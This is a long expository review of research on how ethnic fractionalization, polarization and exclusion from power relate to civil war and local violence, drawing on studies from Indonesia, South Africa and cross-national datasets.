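The government split districts to reduce tension between groups, not at random, so the districts it divided may already have had different trends in violence from the rest. Comparing splits that raised polarization with splits that lowered it helps address this problem, since both kinds of district got new borders. A new capital might also attract reporters, which would increase the number of recorded incidents even if violence did not rise. This could exaggerate violence in new districts generally, but it is less clear why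 it would do so mainly in polarized districts and mainly around mayoral elections.

Splitting a district doesn't change Indonesia's national F or RQ, so a regression that compares countries would predict no change in violence from the new borders. If the district results are right, violence depends on the mix of groups in the area where people compete for power, and a new border can change that area immediately.

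### New villages in Indonesia

Under an earlier policy, the Indonesian government moved two million migrants from different ethnic groups into hundreds of new communities in the 1980s. In *Unity in Diversity?*, Bazzi, Gaduh and colleagues (2019) studied how the mix of groups in each community affected whether people integrated.

This question is hard to answer because people usually have some choice about where they live. Those who are comfortable with other groups are more likely to move to a mixed town, which may then look well integrated because of who chose it. A government resettlement program reduces this problem, because officials created the communities and brought the settlers there. But the resettlement study, unlike the study of district borders, compares different places, so its results depend on the communities' ethnic mixes being unrelated to other things that affect integration,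 such as land quality.

The study's main outcome was social integration, measured by whether people spoke the national language at home, whether they married outside their group, and what they named their children. Integration was greater in fractionalized communities, which had many small groups. In polarized communities, which had a few large groups, people became more attached to their own ethnic group and integration declined.

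One simple explanation is daily contact. In a village with ten equal groups, nine out of ten people you meet at random belong to another group, so a common language is useful and it is hard to live only among your own group. In a village with two equal groups, half the people you meet share your ethnicity. You can find friends, a spouse and a trading partner within your group, and the other group is large enough to look like a rival.

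The result for marriage could be partly arithmetic. If people chose spouses at random, the share of mixed marriages would equal F, which is 90 percent with ten equal groups and 50 percent with two, so more intermarriage in fractionalized villages doesn't by itself mean that people there care less about ethnicity. Home language and children's names are better evidence, although mixed couples probably account for some of the effect on those too.

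Both patterns were weaker in villages where the groups lived in separate areas. This supports the explanation based on contact, since people in a segregated village mostly meet members of their own group, whatever the village's overall mix.

Bazzi and colleagues also report similar patterns in social capital (trust and cooperation within a community), public goods and ethnic conflict, with villages that had a few large groups doing worse and villages that had many small ones doing better. This conflict is within villages, and a village can have bad ethnic relations for decades without anyone there taking up arms against the state. The study is relevant to civil war mainly because it suggests that the mix of groups affects how strongly people identify with their group, which the contest model takes as given. In that model's terms, the larger groups may have become more cohesive, which would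 make them fight harder over any kind of prize.

The two Indonesian studies have similar findings on polarization but seemingly conflicting ones on diversity. More groups made the villages more integrated, but borders that made districts more homogeneous reduced conflict. This may be because villagers deal with one another every day, and those in the resettlement program had years to adjust. Two groups in the same district may live far apart and meet mainly as voters for rival candidates. Adding small groups to such a district creates more competitors for the budget without much of the contact that helped the villages.

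### South Africa at the end of apartheid

In South Africa, the mix of groups changed because people became free to move. Under apartheid, the white government's system of racial separation, officials established ten "homelands" for black ethnic groups and forced 3.5 million people to relocate to them in less than thirty years. The government restored free movement in 1990 and 1991. Between 1991 and 1996, about 2.5 million black South Africans moved between districts, and the average district lost close to 9 percent of its black residents to these moves.

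These were also the years of the transition to democracy, with the first democratic elections in April 1994. Most armed confrontations were between mainly black groups, above all the African National Congress (ANC) and the Inkatha Freedom Party (IFP). The ANC wanted a centralized, non-racial state and drew much of its support from urban youth and workers. The IFP drew its support through traditional Zulu chiefs and wanted more power for the regions.

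Amodio and Chiovelli (2018), in *Ethnicity and violence during democratic transitions*, used census data to calculate how ethnic polarization within each district's black population changed over this period. The number of armed confrontations between black-dominated groups increased more in districts where polarization increased more.

Amodio and Chiovelli found that immigration had no systematic relationship with violence unless it changed the ethnic mix. This counts against the alternative explanation that newcomers cause trouble whoever they are, for instance by competing for housing and work. Suppose newcomers equal to a tenth of the population arrive in a district split 70–30. If they are also split 70–30, RQ stays at 0.84. If they all belong to the smaller group, RQ rises to 0.93, and only this second kind of migration was associated with more violence.

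The result also held in comparisons limited to districts within the same cluster of neighbors. This makes it less likely that a regional factor, such as one party's strength in a province, explains the pattern.

A harder problem is that violence affects where people live. Amodio and Chiovelli quote an April 1992 newspaper report in which Zulu residents say their Xhosa and Tsonga neighbors have fled. The groups had lived together there for years, and one Zulu resident said he did not know why they were now fighting. Amodio and Chiovelli use the story to show how suddenly ethnicity had come to matter, but it also shows fighting changing a neighborhood's ethnic mix, the reverse of the effect they want to measure.

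They dealt with this by using an instrumental variable, something that affects the mix of groups but should have no other connection to the violence. They used each district's ethnic make-up from before the segregation laws were fully in force to predict how polarization would change once people could move again. The prediction works to the extent that people returned to areas their group had lived in before. The fighting of the 1990s can't have caused the old make-up, which predates it. The relationship between polarization and violence remained positive.

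This method assumes that the old ethnic mix had no other effect on the later violence, which nobody can fully test. Districts where many people had been forced out might have had more disputes over land when the laws ended, even without any change in polarization. Amodio and Chiovelli mostly describe polarization as a strong correlate of violence, which seems the right level of confidence. Their design still rules out far more alternative explanations than a comparison of countries does.

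### Why the violence came when it did

Ethnic divisions in South Africa were much older than the transition, but opposition to apartheid was fairly united until 1979. It split as the end of white rule approached and black parties began to compete over who would govern. Amodio and Chiovelli argue that ethnicity was a convenient way for these parties to sort people into camps and recruit fighters. In the 1994 election, support for the major black parties was more polarized in districts where the black population was more ethnically polarized.

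Local power was valuable because the new district councils would allocate land. The ANC favored land reform, while the IFP wanted chiefs to keep deciding who got land. Polarization was more strongly associated with violence in districts with better farmland, where this decision mattered more.

Amodio and Chiovelli expected polarization to be the relevant index because they interpret the struggle as one over political power, a public prize. The farmland result only partly fits this interpretation, since control of land policy is a public prize but the land itself is a private one. As with government jobs in Indonesia, the evidence that polarization is dangerous when a lot is at stake is clearer than the evidence that the prize has to be public.

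At a given level of polarization, districts also had more violence when some black ethnic groups had a much larger share of top earners than others. This inequality was most strongly associated with violence where the groups also differed in size, such as where a large group was poor and a small one was rich. RQ alone would miss that last case because its polarization score would be low.

### From local violence to civil war

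The South African fighting was much closer to civil war than the Indonesian incidents were. Roughly 20,000 people were killed during the decade of transition from about 1985, including those who died in the uprising against the white government. *Voting and violence in KwaZulu-Natal's no-go areas*, a case study of the province where the IFP was based, calls the conflict there "civil war-scale" and describes how both parties used large-scale violence to control territory.

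Even so, the ANC and the IFP were fighting each other, and standard lists of civil wars such as PRIO's include only conflicts in which the government is one of the sides. A group strong enough to drive its neighbors out of a district may have no chance against a national army. This limits what we can learn from any study of local violence about rebellion, where the ability to survive the state's response matters as much as the desire to fight.

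Local clashes can also stay local. A dispute over a mayor's office in one Indonesian district gives people elsewhere little reason to join in. In South Africa, the same two parties competed in many districts and for national power, so local fights were part of a larger one. Local polarization probably matters more for civil war when national organizations connect the districts like this.

Amodio and Chiovelli mention one earlier study that used local census data from an actual civil war. In it, the economist Natalija Novta (2016) examined how fighting spread between municipalities in Bosnia. But Novta used the ethnic mix from 1991 only, so the study doesn't show how violence within a municipality changed as its mix changed. Guarnieri's study of African ethnic groups is more relevant to civil war than any of the local studies, because it concerns fighting over government power. But in that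 study each group's distance from the rulers changed, not its size, so it leaves open whether a country would become more likely to have a civil war if its many small groups were replaced by two large ones.

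## Do other features of a country predict civil war better?

F and RQ depend only on group sizes, so a country split 60–40 between two groups gets the same scores whether they share the cabinet or the larger group excludes the smaller from every important office. Yet in Guarnieri's African data, a group's risk of fighting changed depending on which group was in power. Many political scientists now think access to state power predicts civil war better than group sizes do.

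### Exclusion from state power

Cederman and Girardin (2007), in *Beyond Fractionalization*, proposed an index called N*, which combines group sizes with information about which group holds power. It compares the ruling group with each of the other groups, and rises as the others become larger relative to the rulers. In a country split 80–20, N* is much higher if the smaller group governs. The idea comes from the philosopher Ernest Gellner, who argued that nationalists find it especially intolerable when the rulers belong to a different nation from most of the people they rule.

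In data on Eurasia and North Africa, N* predicted the onset of civil war. But *Ethnic Minority Rule and Civil War Onset* (Fearon, Kasara and Laitin 2007) showed that the result depended on very few cases. Of the 89 countries in the sample, Cederman and Girardin had coded only Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and the United Arab Emirates as under minority rule, and the first three had civil wars. The table gives the coefficient on N* when those countries are dropped or when one or two codings are changed.

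| Version | Coefficient on N* | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Original coding | 1.74 | 0.66 |
| Without the four minority-ruled countries | 0.68 | 2.26 |
| Syria recoded as minority-ruled | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Syria recoded, and Lebanon recoded as sharing power | 0.07 | 0.76 |

Both changes are reasonable. Cederman and Girardin had treated Syria as a coalition of Sunnis and Alawites, although the Assads, an Alawite family, had ruled it since 1970. A 1943 pact divided Lebanon's top posts among its main groups. Fearon and colleagues suspected that coders would have called Lebanon a success for power-sharing if war had not broken out in 1975.

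Cederman and Girardin also objected that F implies a theory about individuals who meet at random, whereas wars are fights between groups. Fearon and colleagues replied that F fits a theory about groups just as well. If conflict between any two groups arises at a rate proportional to the product of their population shares, the total rate over all pairs is proportional to F.

They then ran a broader test, using the ethnicity of the head of state in 161 countries from 1945 to 1999. Civil wars started in about 1.5 percent of years under a leader from the largest group, and in 2.1 to 2.3 percent of years under a leader from any other group. With the usual controls, minority leadership raised the odds of war by 34 to 44 percent, depending on the coding. Only the highest estimate was significant even at the 10 percent level. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a slight reduction to more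 than a doubling, so the test does not rule out a sizable effect.

A leader's ethnicity is also a rough guide to which ethnic group holds power. Georgians did not dominate the Soviet Union under Stalin, who was Georgian, and French speakers did not dominate Canada under the three French Quebecers who had been prime minister. Fearon and colleagues recoded the most obvious such cases before producing their highest estimate.

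One of their counterexamples to the theory that minority rule causes war suggests a better, broader version, that groups without a share of power are more likely to rebel whoever rules them. Kurds rebelled in Iraq, where a minority governed, but also in Turkey and Iran, where the largest group governed.

### The Ethnic Power Relations data

*Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?* (Cederman, Wimmer and Min 2010) tested the broader claim with a new dataset, Ethnic Power Relations (EPR). Nearly a hundred country experts helped identify the politically relevant ethnic groups in 155 countries and record each group's access to executive power from 1946 to 2005. A group counts as relevant if at least one organization claims to represent it in national politics, or if the state discriminates against it. A group's status can change from year to year, which Cederman and Girardin's coding did not allow.

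The outcome is the onset of a conflict between the government and an organization that fights for the group's ethnic aims and recruits mainly from that group, with at least 25 battle deaths in a year. The data contain 146 such onsets in 29,519 group-years.

| Group's status | Group-years | Onsets | Onsets per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior partner in government | 2,884 | 9 | 0.31% |
| Junior partner in government | 5,357 | 18 | 0.34% |
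| Regional autonomy only | 5,433 | 13 | 0.24% |
| Powerless | 7,482 | 45 | 0.60% |
| Discriminated against | 4,506 | 42 | 0.93% |
| Separatist autonomy | 476 | 19 | 3.99% |

Cederman and colleagues compare a rate of 0.66 percent for excluded groups (the last four rows) with 0.23 percent for included ones. But the second rate includes groups that govern alone or nearly alone, which by definition cannot rebel against the state. Without them, the rate for included groups is 0.33 percent, so the raw risk is about twice as high for excluded groups.

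Their regression also leaves out the governing groups, and it controls for group size, past conflict, recent loss of power, and the country's income and population. Excluded groups were about three times as likely to rebel, with a 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio of roughly two to nearly six. A loss of power in the previous two years raised the risk about fivefold, and each earlier conflict more than doubled it.

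The last row of the table is partly circular, because a group enters that category when its leaders declare independence, and every separatist group in the data fought at some point. The other findings hold without it. Groups with regional autonomy have no share of central power, yet they rebelled slightly less often than groups in the cabinet. Perhaps some regional power is enough for many groups, or governments may grant autonomy mostly where they face little danger.

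The estimate for exclusion hardly changed when Cederman and colleagues controlled for world region, compared groups and years within the same country, or counted only conflicts with more than 1,000 battle deaths. Fearon and colleagues had objected to all such studies that minorities may find it easier to gain office where ethnic relations are relaxed, as in Switzerland, in which case comparing countries would understate the danger of exclusion. The comparison within countries partly answers this objection because it removes any such difference that is constant over time.

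Governments may still exclude the very groups they expect to rebel. Where a group's status changed in the same year that a conflict broke out, the coders recorded its status before the fighting. This keeps exclusion that punished a rebellion from being counted as its cause, but a government that fears a rebellion may exclude a group years earlier. The experts also knew which groups had rebelled when they judged how much power each had held. Their judgments leave room for disagreement. Cederman coded Lebanon as minority-ruled in 2007, but in the 2010 article it appears as a case of infighting among partners who share power.

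### Does exclusion replace group size?

Cederman and colleagues advise researchers to stop debating whether diversity or polarization breeds conflict and to look for dangerous distributions of power. Their regressions do not quite justify this advice, because they include neither F nor RQ. They do include each group's size. Doubling an excluded group's share of the population raised the odds of rebellion by about 28 percent, while size made no clear difference among groups with a share of power.

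So polarization and exclusion may work together. A country with a large minority has a high RQ, but on this evidence the minority's size mainly raises the risk of war if the government excludes it. If governments often exclude large minorities, polarization would predict war in a regression that omits exclusion.

*Ethnic Politics and Armed Conflict* (Wimmer, Cederman and Min, 2009) used EPR to study the same question at the level of countries. It found that highly diverse countries were not more prone to conflict, but that rebellion was more likely where the state excluded a large part of the population. It also found that violent infighting was more likely where many competing elites shared power, so including every group carries its own risk, which grows with the number of groups.

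The evidence on infighting is thin because the 2010 article has only 27 onsets by groups in government. One finding is that a group in government is more likely to fight if it represents more people than a more powerful partner does. Just three cases fit that description, in Burundi, Chad and Lebanon, though according to the article, the one in Chad had more to do with a past loss of power.

Later researchers have studied what a group could win by fighting as well as what it lacks. In *Power Mismatch and Civil Conflict*, Morelli, Ogliari and Hong (2023) estimated the military strength of ethnic groups in Africa and the Middle East by applying machine learning to group characteristics and the outcomes of past conflicts. They found that conflict was linked to the gap between a group's military and political power. This finding is close to Esteban and Ray's two-stage model of when groups choose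 war. It also suggests that exclusion alone so rarely leads to rebellion because most excluded groups are too weak to gain from one.

A group's wealth relative to the national average also helps predict conflict. Cederman and Weidmann combined maps of where groups live with estimates of local wealth, and found that in very unequal societies both rich and poor groups fought more often than groups near the average. Grievance explains the poor groups more easily than the rich ones, though a wealthy region may resent paying for the rest of the country.

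*Ethnic dominance and exclusion* (2022) describes the emphasis on power as a widely held view. This emphasis also affects policy. Good Authority, a political science site, pointed out that if civil wars come mainly from weak states, outsiders should help rebuild those states, but if they come from exclusion, outsiders should press governments to be more inclusive. The EPR results give some support to both, because doubling a country's income per head was associated with about 22 percent lower odds of rebellion even after controlling for exclusion.

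### Diversity among individuals

F and RQ treat everyone in an ethnic group as identical, so a country with a single group scores zero on both. Arbatlı, Ashraf and colleagues argue in *Diversity and Conflict* (working paper 2015, revised 2019, published 2020) that differences between individuals, including members of the same group, matter more than either index.

They measure these differences with genetic data. Geneticists use an index called expected heterozygosity, the probability that two people drawn at random carry different variants of a gene. Its formula is the formula for F with gene variants in place of ethnic groups, averaged over many places in the genome:

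H = 1 − (average over genes of Σp²)

where p is the share of a variant in the population. The data come from 53 ethnic groups around the world and use stretches of DNA that have no direct effect on the body.

War and migration can change a population's genetic diversity, so Arbatlı and colleagues predict diversity from how far the population's ancestors traveled from East Africa instead of using observed values. As humans spread across the world, small groups repeatedly left to found new settlements, each taking only part of the diversity of the population it left. Populations at the end of the longest routes are therefore the least diverse. For each country, the measure combines the predicted diversity of its current people's ancestral populations with the predicted genetic distances between those populations.

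The data cover 150 countries from 1960 to 2017. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of diversity, roughly from South Korea to the Democratic Republic of the Congo, raised the probability of conflict in a five-year period from 18 to 34 percent. The yearly probability of a new conflict rose from 1 to 4 percent. All these figures use the threshold of 25 battle deaths a year.

The regressions also included F and a measure of polarization. Once the model contained population diversity, F was not significant, and polarization was significant in only one version, at the 10 percent level. When Arbatlı and colleagues separated diversity within ancestral groups from diversity between them, diversity within groups had the larger and more precisely estimated effect.

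Their explanation is that people in more diverse populations trust one another less, disagree more about what the government should provide, and are more unequal in traits that the economy rewards. This fits poorly with the contest model, in which groups fight harder when their members are united. It would better explain fights within groups, for which the paper reports its largest estimate. The yearly probability of factional conflict within a group rose from 6 to 60 percent over the same range of diversity.

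### How far to trust the diversity result

This approach is valid only if migratory distance from Africa has no connection to conflict except through diversity. Arbatlı and colleagues consider several other possible connections. People who traveled farther may have differed in their average traits as well as in their diversity, but distance from Africa is unrelated to average height, weight or skin color after controlling for latitude. Distance could also reflect remoteness from early centers of technology, or differences in soil and terrain, but the results held when they controlled for these. The results also held in a sample limited to Africa, Europe and Asia, where migration since 1500 has changed populations less.

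These checks are useful, but they can't account for everything that changes gradually along the same routes. Neighboring countries have almost the same migratory distance, so 150 countries provide much less independent information than 150 unrelated cases would. The DNA in question also has no direct effect on the body, so the argument depends on using it as a proxy for differences in behavior that nobody has measured in these populations.

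The measure was controversial before anyone applied it to war. Ashraf and Galor first used it in 2013 to explain differences in national income. A group of anthropologists and other scholars replied in *Is Poverty in Our Genes?* (2013) that Ashraf and Galor had used weak data and misunderstood the science.

The comparison with polarization is also less decisive than it looks. The polarization measure in these regressions uses the most finely divided list of languages. In Esteban and colleagues' tests, the sizes-only index did badly with that kind of list, but P did not. The effects of P and population diversity are also similar in size. Moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile of P raised the probability of conflict by 16 percentage points, and the same rise required a larger move in population diversity, from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

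The paper's headline estimate is 2.3 additional conflict outbreaks per country over the whole period, compared with an average of 1.2. This estimate matches the result from the regression that uses migratory distance as an instrumental variable. The ordinary regression with the same controls implies about half as many additional outbreaks, roughly 1.2.

### Who decides which groups count?

Unlike F and RQ, genetic diversity at least does not depend on a list of ethnic groups. Three of the best-known civil wars of the 1990s happened in Rwanda, Burundi and Somalia, where a list based on language would show almost no divisions. Hutu and Tutsi share a language in both Rwanda and Burundi, and nearly everyone in Somalia speaks Somali, although political divisions there follow clan. The table uses rounded shares for Rwanda and Burundi, and treats Somalia's clans as five families of equal size for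 simplicity.

| Country | How the list divides people | F | RQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda, Burundi | By language: one group | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Hutu 85%, Tutsi 15% | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Somalia | By language: one group | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Five equal clan families | 0.80 | 0.64 |

Somalia is either one of the most homogeneous countries in the world or one of the more fractionalized, depending on whether a list of ethnic groups includes clans. Researchers who know that Somali clans fought a war have good reason to count them, but if they look for hidden divisions only in countries that had wars, their indices will appear to predict war better than they do. EPR has a problem here too, because its definition of ethnicity leaves out clans that define membership by descent, which would exclude the divisions that matter most in Somali politics.

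Classifying the wars raises the same problem. The political scientist Monica Toft identified 41 civil wars in which religion was central. Bormann, Cederman and Vogt (2024) report in *Getting Religion Wrong* that Toft's own documentation describes religion's role as ambiguous or disputed in 19 of them. In Kashmir, for instance, Islamists largely replaced a secular nationalist movement only after the war had begun.

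Bormann and colleagues record up to three languages and three religions for each group, instead of categorizing whole wars. They then test whether groups that differ from the rulers in language or in religion are more likely to fight them. Linguistic differences predicted conflict at least as well as religious ones, which gives some support to measuring distance by language. The method can't detect wars between people who share a language and a religion, such as a religious movement fighting a government of the same faith.

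Even an accurate list of ethnic groups can include divisions that nobody fights over. The political scientist Daniel Posner described an unusually clear example in *The Political Salience of Cultural Difference* (2004). The border between Malawi and Zambia, which colonial administrators drew, runs through the lands of the Chewas and the Tumbukas. The two peoples differ in language and customs in the same ways on both sides, but they were political adversaries in Malawi and allies in Zambia.

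Posner argues that both groups are large relative to Malawi's population, so a politician there can build a following on either one. In Zambia both are too small to help much in a national contest, and politicians from the two groups gain more by working together. This counts against any measure that gives a pair of groups the same distance everywhere. But it partly supports the low weight that RQ gives to small groups, because it suggests that group size can affect which divisions become political. Posner studied political rivalry and attitudes, not war, so the example doesn't show that group size affects the risk of conflict.

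The danger of minority rule may also depend on how much ethnicity matters to people. In *Ethnic Minority Rule and Civil War Onset*, Miodownik (2011) simulated two rival groups and concluded that the effect of minority rule was less simple than earlier work had assumed. It depended on the importance of ethnicity, and on the government's fiscal policy and natural resources.

### Polarization between parties

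Researchers can also avoid relying on lists of ethnic groups by studying the organizations that compete for power. Padarha (2025), in *Party Ideologies and Political Polarization-Driven Conflicts*, measured how far political parties disagreed on 15 issues in 94 countries of the Global South from 1989 to 2023. For each issue, the index is the standard deviation of the parties' positions, weighted by their seats in parliament and scaled so that two equal blocs at opposite extremes score 1.

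Countries whose parties disagreed more about the role of religion had more conflict events and more deaths per head. Countries also had more events when their parties disagreed more about gender equality, but fewer when they disagreed more about political pluralism. Religion stood out in the Middle East and Africa, while minority rights stood out in Latin America and the Asia-Pacific.

The pattern fits the view that the division that matters for civil war is the one along which people actually compete. But the first set of regressions tests 15 issues against two outcomes, and seven of the 30 estimates are significant at the 10 percent level, when about three would be by chance. War may also drive parties apart, and the study cannot separate this from the effect of party divisions on war.

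This index is closer to fractionalization with distances than to RQ. Splitting a party into two parties with the same positions leaves the score unchanged, so the size of a bloc's organization adds nothing to antagonism. The index sets what Esteban and Ray call identification to zero, so it isn't polarization in their sense either.

### Significance and forecasting

All of these studies test whether a variable is associated with war after controlling for others. A variable can have such an association and still be a poor predictor of where the next war will start.

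In the EPR data, an analyst who raised an alarm every year for every excluded group would have covered 119 of the 146 onsets, or 82 percent, but more than 99 percent of the 17,897 alarms would have been false. Exclusion roughly triples a very small risk, so the risk for an excluded group in any given year is still small.

Pseudo-R² is a rough measure of how well a model fits the data. It is 0 if the model does no better than assigning every case the average risk, and approaches 1 as the model's predictions become perfect. In Montalvo and Reynal-Querol's 2005 study, adding polarization raised pseudo-R² from 0.10 to 0.12. In Esteban and colleagues' 2012 study, adding a marker for conflict in the previous period raised it from 0.13 to 0.37. Recent conflict therefore improved the fit far more than polarization did, although both variables were highly significant.

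Both figures measure how well a model fits the data used to estimate it. A stricter test is to estimate the model on one part of the data and see how well it predicts the rest. In *The Perils of Policy by P-Value* (2010), Michael Ward, Brian Greenhill and Kristin Bakke applied this test to the well-known models of Fearon and Laitin and of Collier and Hoeffler.

Even on the original data, the models rarely identified wars in advance. If an alarm requires a predicted risk of at least 50 percent, Fearon and Laitin's model caught none of 107 onsets, and Collier and Hoeffler's caught 3 of 46, with five false alarms. Lowering the bar to 10 percent raised the totals to 15 and 34, at a cost of 66 and 111 false alarms. (Collier and Hoeffler used five-year periods, in which the risk of war is naturally higher than in a single year.)

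Ward and colleagues also removed variables one at a time to see how much each contributed to the predictions. Some statistically significant variables added almost nothing, while income per head and population accounted for much of the predictive power. A variable's p-value is therefore a poor guide to whether it helps identify countries at risk. Neither model was built for forecasting, so failing at it does not show that the estimated effects are wrong.

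Researchers have since built systems for that purpose. One of the best known is ViEWS, which Uppsala University and PRIO run. Every month it forecasts deaths from armed conflict up to three years ahead, both for countries and for small squares on a map. Its most useful information is the recent history of violence in a place and its surroundings, which it combines with slower-moving data such as economic development and political institutions. In a forecasting competition that the ViEWS team described in 2025, some of the benchmarks that entrants tried to beat used only past death counts.

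A fixed ethnic score can add little to forecasts like these. It can help rank countries by long-run risk, but it can't indicate when fighting will start, because it is the same in the month before a war as in the previous ten years of peace.

Recent violence has the opposite weakness. It predicts very well whether a war will continue, but it gives no warning in a country that has long been at peace. The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call this "the hard problem" of conflict prediction. They found that the topics in newspaper coverage provide some warning in such countries.

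How well past conflict predicts war is also weak evidence about what causes it. If polarization helped to start a war in 1985 and to prolong it, a forecast for 1995 that uses the earlier fighting as a predictor already reflects much of that effect, and adding the country's RQ will barely improve it.

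## Do many small groups stay separate?

A country's ethnic score can quickly become outdated if its groups form alliances. For example, a country of twenty equal groups has an F of 0.95 and a polarization score (RQ) of 0.19. If the groups form two blocs of ten, and we count each bloc as one group, F falls to 0.50 and RQ rises to its maximum of 1.00, even though the population has not changed.

A researcher using census data would still record 0.19. Horowitz expects very diverse countries to be calm because their coalitions keep shifting, so his argument would fail if two such blocs formed and lasted.

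### Why two groups might not ally against a third

Two allied groups are stronger than either one alone, but both will want the prize if they win. Suppose three groups have equal forces, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total. Each group has a one-third chance if it fights alone. If two of them ally, they win two-thirds of the time and then fight each other on even terms, so each still has a one-third chance of getting the prize. In *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts*, a survey of these models, Bloch (2010) calls this the paradox of alliance formation.

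Allying becomes worse than useless once groups can choose how hard to fight. Esteban and Sákovics (2002), in *Olson vs. Coase*, modeled two groups that join against a third, with each ally deciding its own effort. If the allies win, they fight each other. For three equal groups and a prize worth 1, their equations give:

| | No alliance | Two groups ally |
|---|---|---|
| Each ally's chance of getting the prize | 33% | 23% |
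| Third group's chance of getting the prize | 33% | 54% |
| Each ally's expected gain after costs | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Third group's expected gain after costs | 0.22 | 0.41 |

The allies do badly for two reasons. Beating the third group only leads them into another fight that uses up resources, so the first victory is worth just 0.375 to each of them. Each also leaves some of the fighting to the other. Esteban and Sákovics found that no two groups would both want to ally, however strength was divided among the three. When the groups were equally strong, this held even if two of them wanted similar things, unless those two agreed completely.

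Real groups do ally, so the model must leave something out. Allies may be stronger together than their separate strengths added up, for instance because one group has fighters and the other controls the border. If so, according to Bloch, models with fixed effort predict alliances, often of the weak against the strong. In one version, four groups always form two sides. The three weaker groups unite against the strongest if it is stronger than the two weakest combined, and otherwise the four split two against two.

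Esteban and Sákovics report that groups may form an alliance, at least against a much weaker third party, if they can agree in advance how to divide the prize. But they would have to keep that agreement after victory, when they no longer need each other.

### What happens with twenty groups

Garfinkel (2004) found that alliances tend to reduce the overall severity of conflict, even though the winners fight over the spoils, and that this reduction is generally enough to make groups form alliances. An earlier version, Garfinkel (2002), adds that there is almost no scope for this effect when there are very few contenders, which fits the result for three groups.

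In the simplest version of this kind of model, the twenty groups compete for a private prize worth 1. Each group chooses its own effort, costs rise in step with effort, and the members of the winning bloc fight each other for the prize.

| Blocs | RQ of the blocs | Spending between blocs | Spending inside the winning bloc | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty groups alone | 0.19 | 0.95 | – | 0.95 |
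| Ten blocs of two | 0.36 | 0.225 | 0.50 | 0.725 |
| Five blocs of four | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Two blocs of ten | 1.00 | 0.005 | 0.90 | 0.905 |

When the groups form two blocs of ten, polarization is at its maximum, but the blocs hardly fight each other. Each group expects to gain only 0.01 from its bloc's victory, because it must then compete with its nine allies for the prize. Nearly all the fighting happens inside the winning bloc. Joining a bloc still almost doubles each group's overall expected gain, from 0.0025 to 0.00475.

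These figures depend heavily on how members of a bloc treat one another. If the winners shared the prize equally and peacefully, total spending would be 0.05, because each group would leave most of the effort to its allies. If each bloc acted as a single group, total spending would be 0.50. RQ is 1.00 in all three cases, so we can infer little about the amount of fighting from the merger unless we also know how cohesive the blocs are.

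The theory also doesn't imply that groups will naturally form two blocs. Bloch explains that in Garfinkel's model any set of equal-sized blocs is stable, because a group that leaves expects the other blocs to break up too, and no group wants to join a larger bloc where it would have more rivals for the spoils. But in Hiller's (2011) *Alliance Formation and Coercion in Networks*, groups make alliances in pairs, and those with more allies take more from their enemies. Under these assumptions, either all the groups are allied with one another or they divide into sets of different sizes.

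If all twenty groups formed one alliance, they would waste nothing on fighting. The alliance is stable if each group expects it to collapse completely when anyone leaves. But if the other nineteen would stay together, a group may gain much more by leaving. Each member of the full alliance would get an equal share of a private prize, or 0.05. In the same simple model, a group that left would win 95 percent of the time and expect to gain 0.90. This is because each of the nineteen allies would be fighting for only a nineteenth of the prize and would mostly leave the effort to the others.

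Those odds depend on the model's assumption that a group can spend as much as it likes, so no real group with 5 percent of the population could count on them. But the example shows why a broad alliance is fragile when the prize is private. If the prize were public, such as a policy that all twenty groups wanted and could enjoy in full, leaving would cut a group's expected gain from 1 to 0.25.

### An index based on possible coalitions

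Kovacic and Zoli (2021), in *Ethnic distribution, effective power and conflict*, built alliances into an index of ethnic make-up. They considered every way of dividing a country's groups into two sides. A group is decisive if its side has a majority of the population with it but not without it, and its power is its share of all the decisive cases. Political scientists use the same calculation to measure voting power. The index is

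4Σ[power × π(1 − π)]

which is the RQ index with a group's power in place of one of the π's.

A group's power can be very different from its size. Gabon's four groups make up 41, 38, 13 and 8 percent of the population. Any two of the first three make a majority, so they have equal power, even though the largest is about three times the size of the third. No majority depends on the smallest group, so it has no power.

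In the index, a group with more than half the population has all the power, so Iraq, with groups of 64, 19 and 17 percent, scores higher than Mauritania, with groups of 43, 41 and 16 percent (0.93 against 0.83). RQ ranks them the other way round (0.81 against 0.90). In the data, Iraq had three ethnic conflicts between 1946 and 2005 and Mauritania had none.

Kovacic and Zoli tested the index on the onset of ethnic conflict in 146 countries over those years. Its coefficient was 1.36, with a standard error of 0.50. The coefficients for fractionalization, 1.08 (0.57), and RQ, 0.97 (0.59), just missed statistical significance. The regressions also controlled for the share of the population excluded from government. The results therefore add to the Ethnic Power Relations studies by suggesting that the mix of groups matters even after accounting for exclusion.

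The new index fits only slightly better than the older ones, though, with a pseudo-R² of 0.154 compared with 0.150 for either of the others. When the regression also included the marker for dominance (a largest group with 45 to 90 percent of the population), the new index was significant only at the 9 percent level, while fractionalization was significant at the 1 percent level. Much of the new index's predictive power may come from identifying countries with a majority group.

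The index is also very sensitive to whether the largest group has more than half the population. If another group has a third, an ordinary census error could move the largest group from just under half to just over half and raise the index from 0.81 to almost 1.00.

The index also does not reflect the merger of the twenty groups. Because the groups are the same size, they have equal power, and the index is 0.19, the same as RQ. It treats every possible coalition as equally likely, so its value does not change when a particular one forms.

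### Keeping the losers out

Allies who win a private prize have to keep everyone else from claiming a share. In *On the theory of ethnic conflict*, Caselli and Coleman (2013) argue that many conflicts follow ethnic lines because skin color, religion or language can make it hard for losers to pass as members of the winning group.

In their basic model, a dominant group decides whether to seize a resource that everyone shares. Suppose this group has 60 percent of the population, everyone earns 1, the resource is worth another 0.3 per head, and seizing it destroys a tenth of all income, including income from the resource. Under peace, each member of the group gets 1.30. If no outsider can pass as a member, each gets 1.35 from seizing the resource, so the group seizes it.

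Now suppose passing costs a person 40 percent of their income. Losers would keep passing until the winning group made up 75 percent of the population, when a share of the resource would be worth only what it costs to pass. Because passing is this easy, the original members would end up with 1.26, less than they have in peace, so they leave the resource alone and no one has to pass.

A more valuable resource also attracts more people to the winning side. If passing costs half of a person's income, the group in this example leaves a resource worth 0.1 alone because the gain would not justify the damage. It seizes a resource worth 0.3 but not one worth 0.5, because then every loser would pass. Conflict is therefore most likely at intermediate values. If passing is impossible, however, a more valuable resource always makes conflict more tempting.

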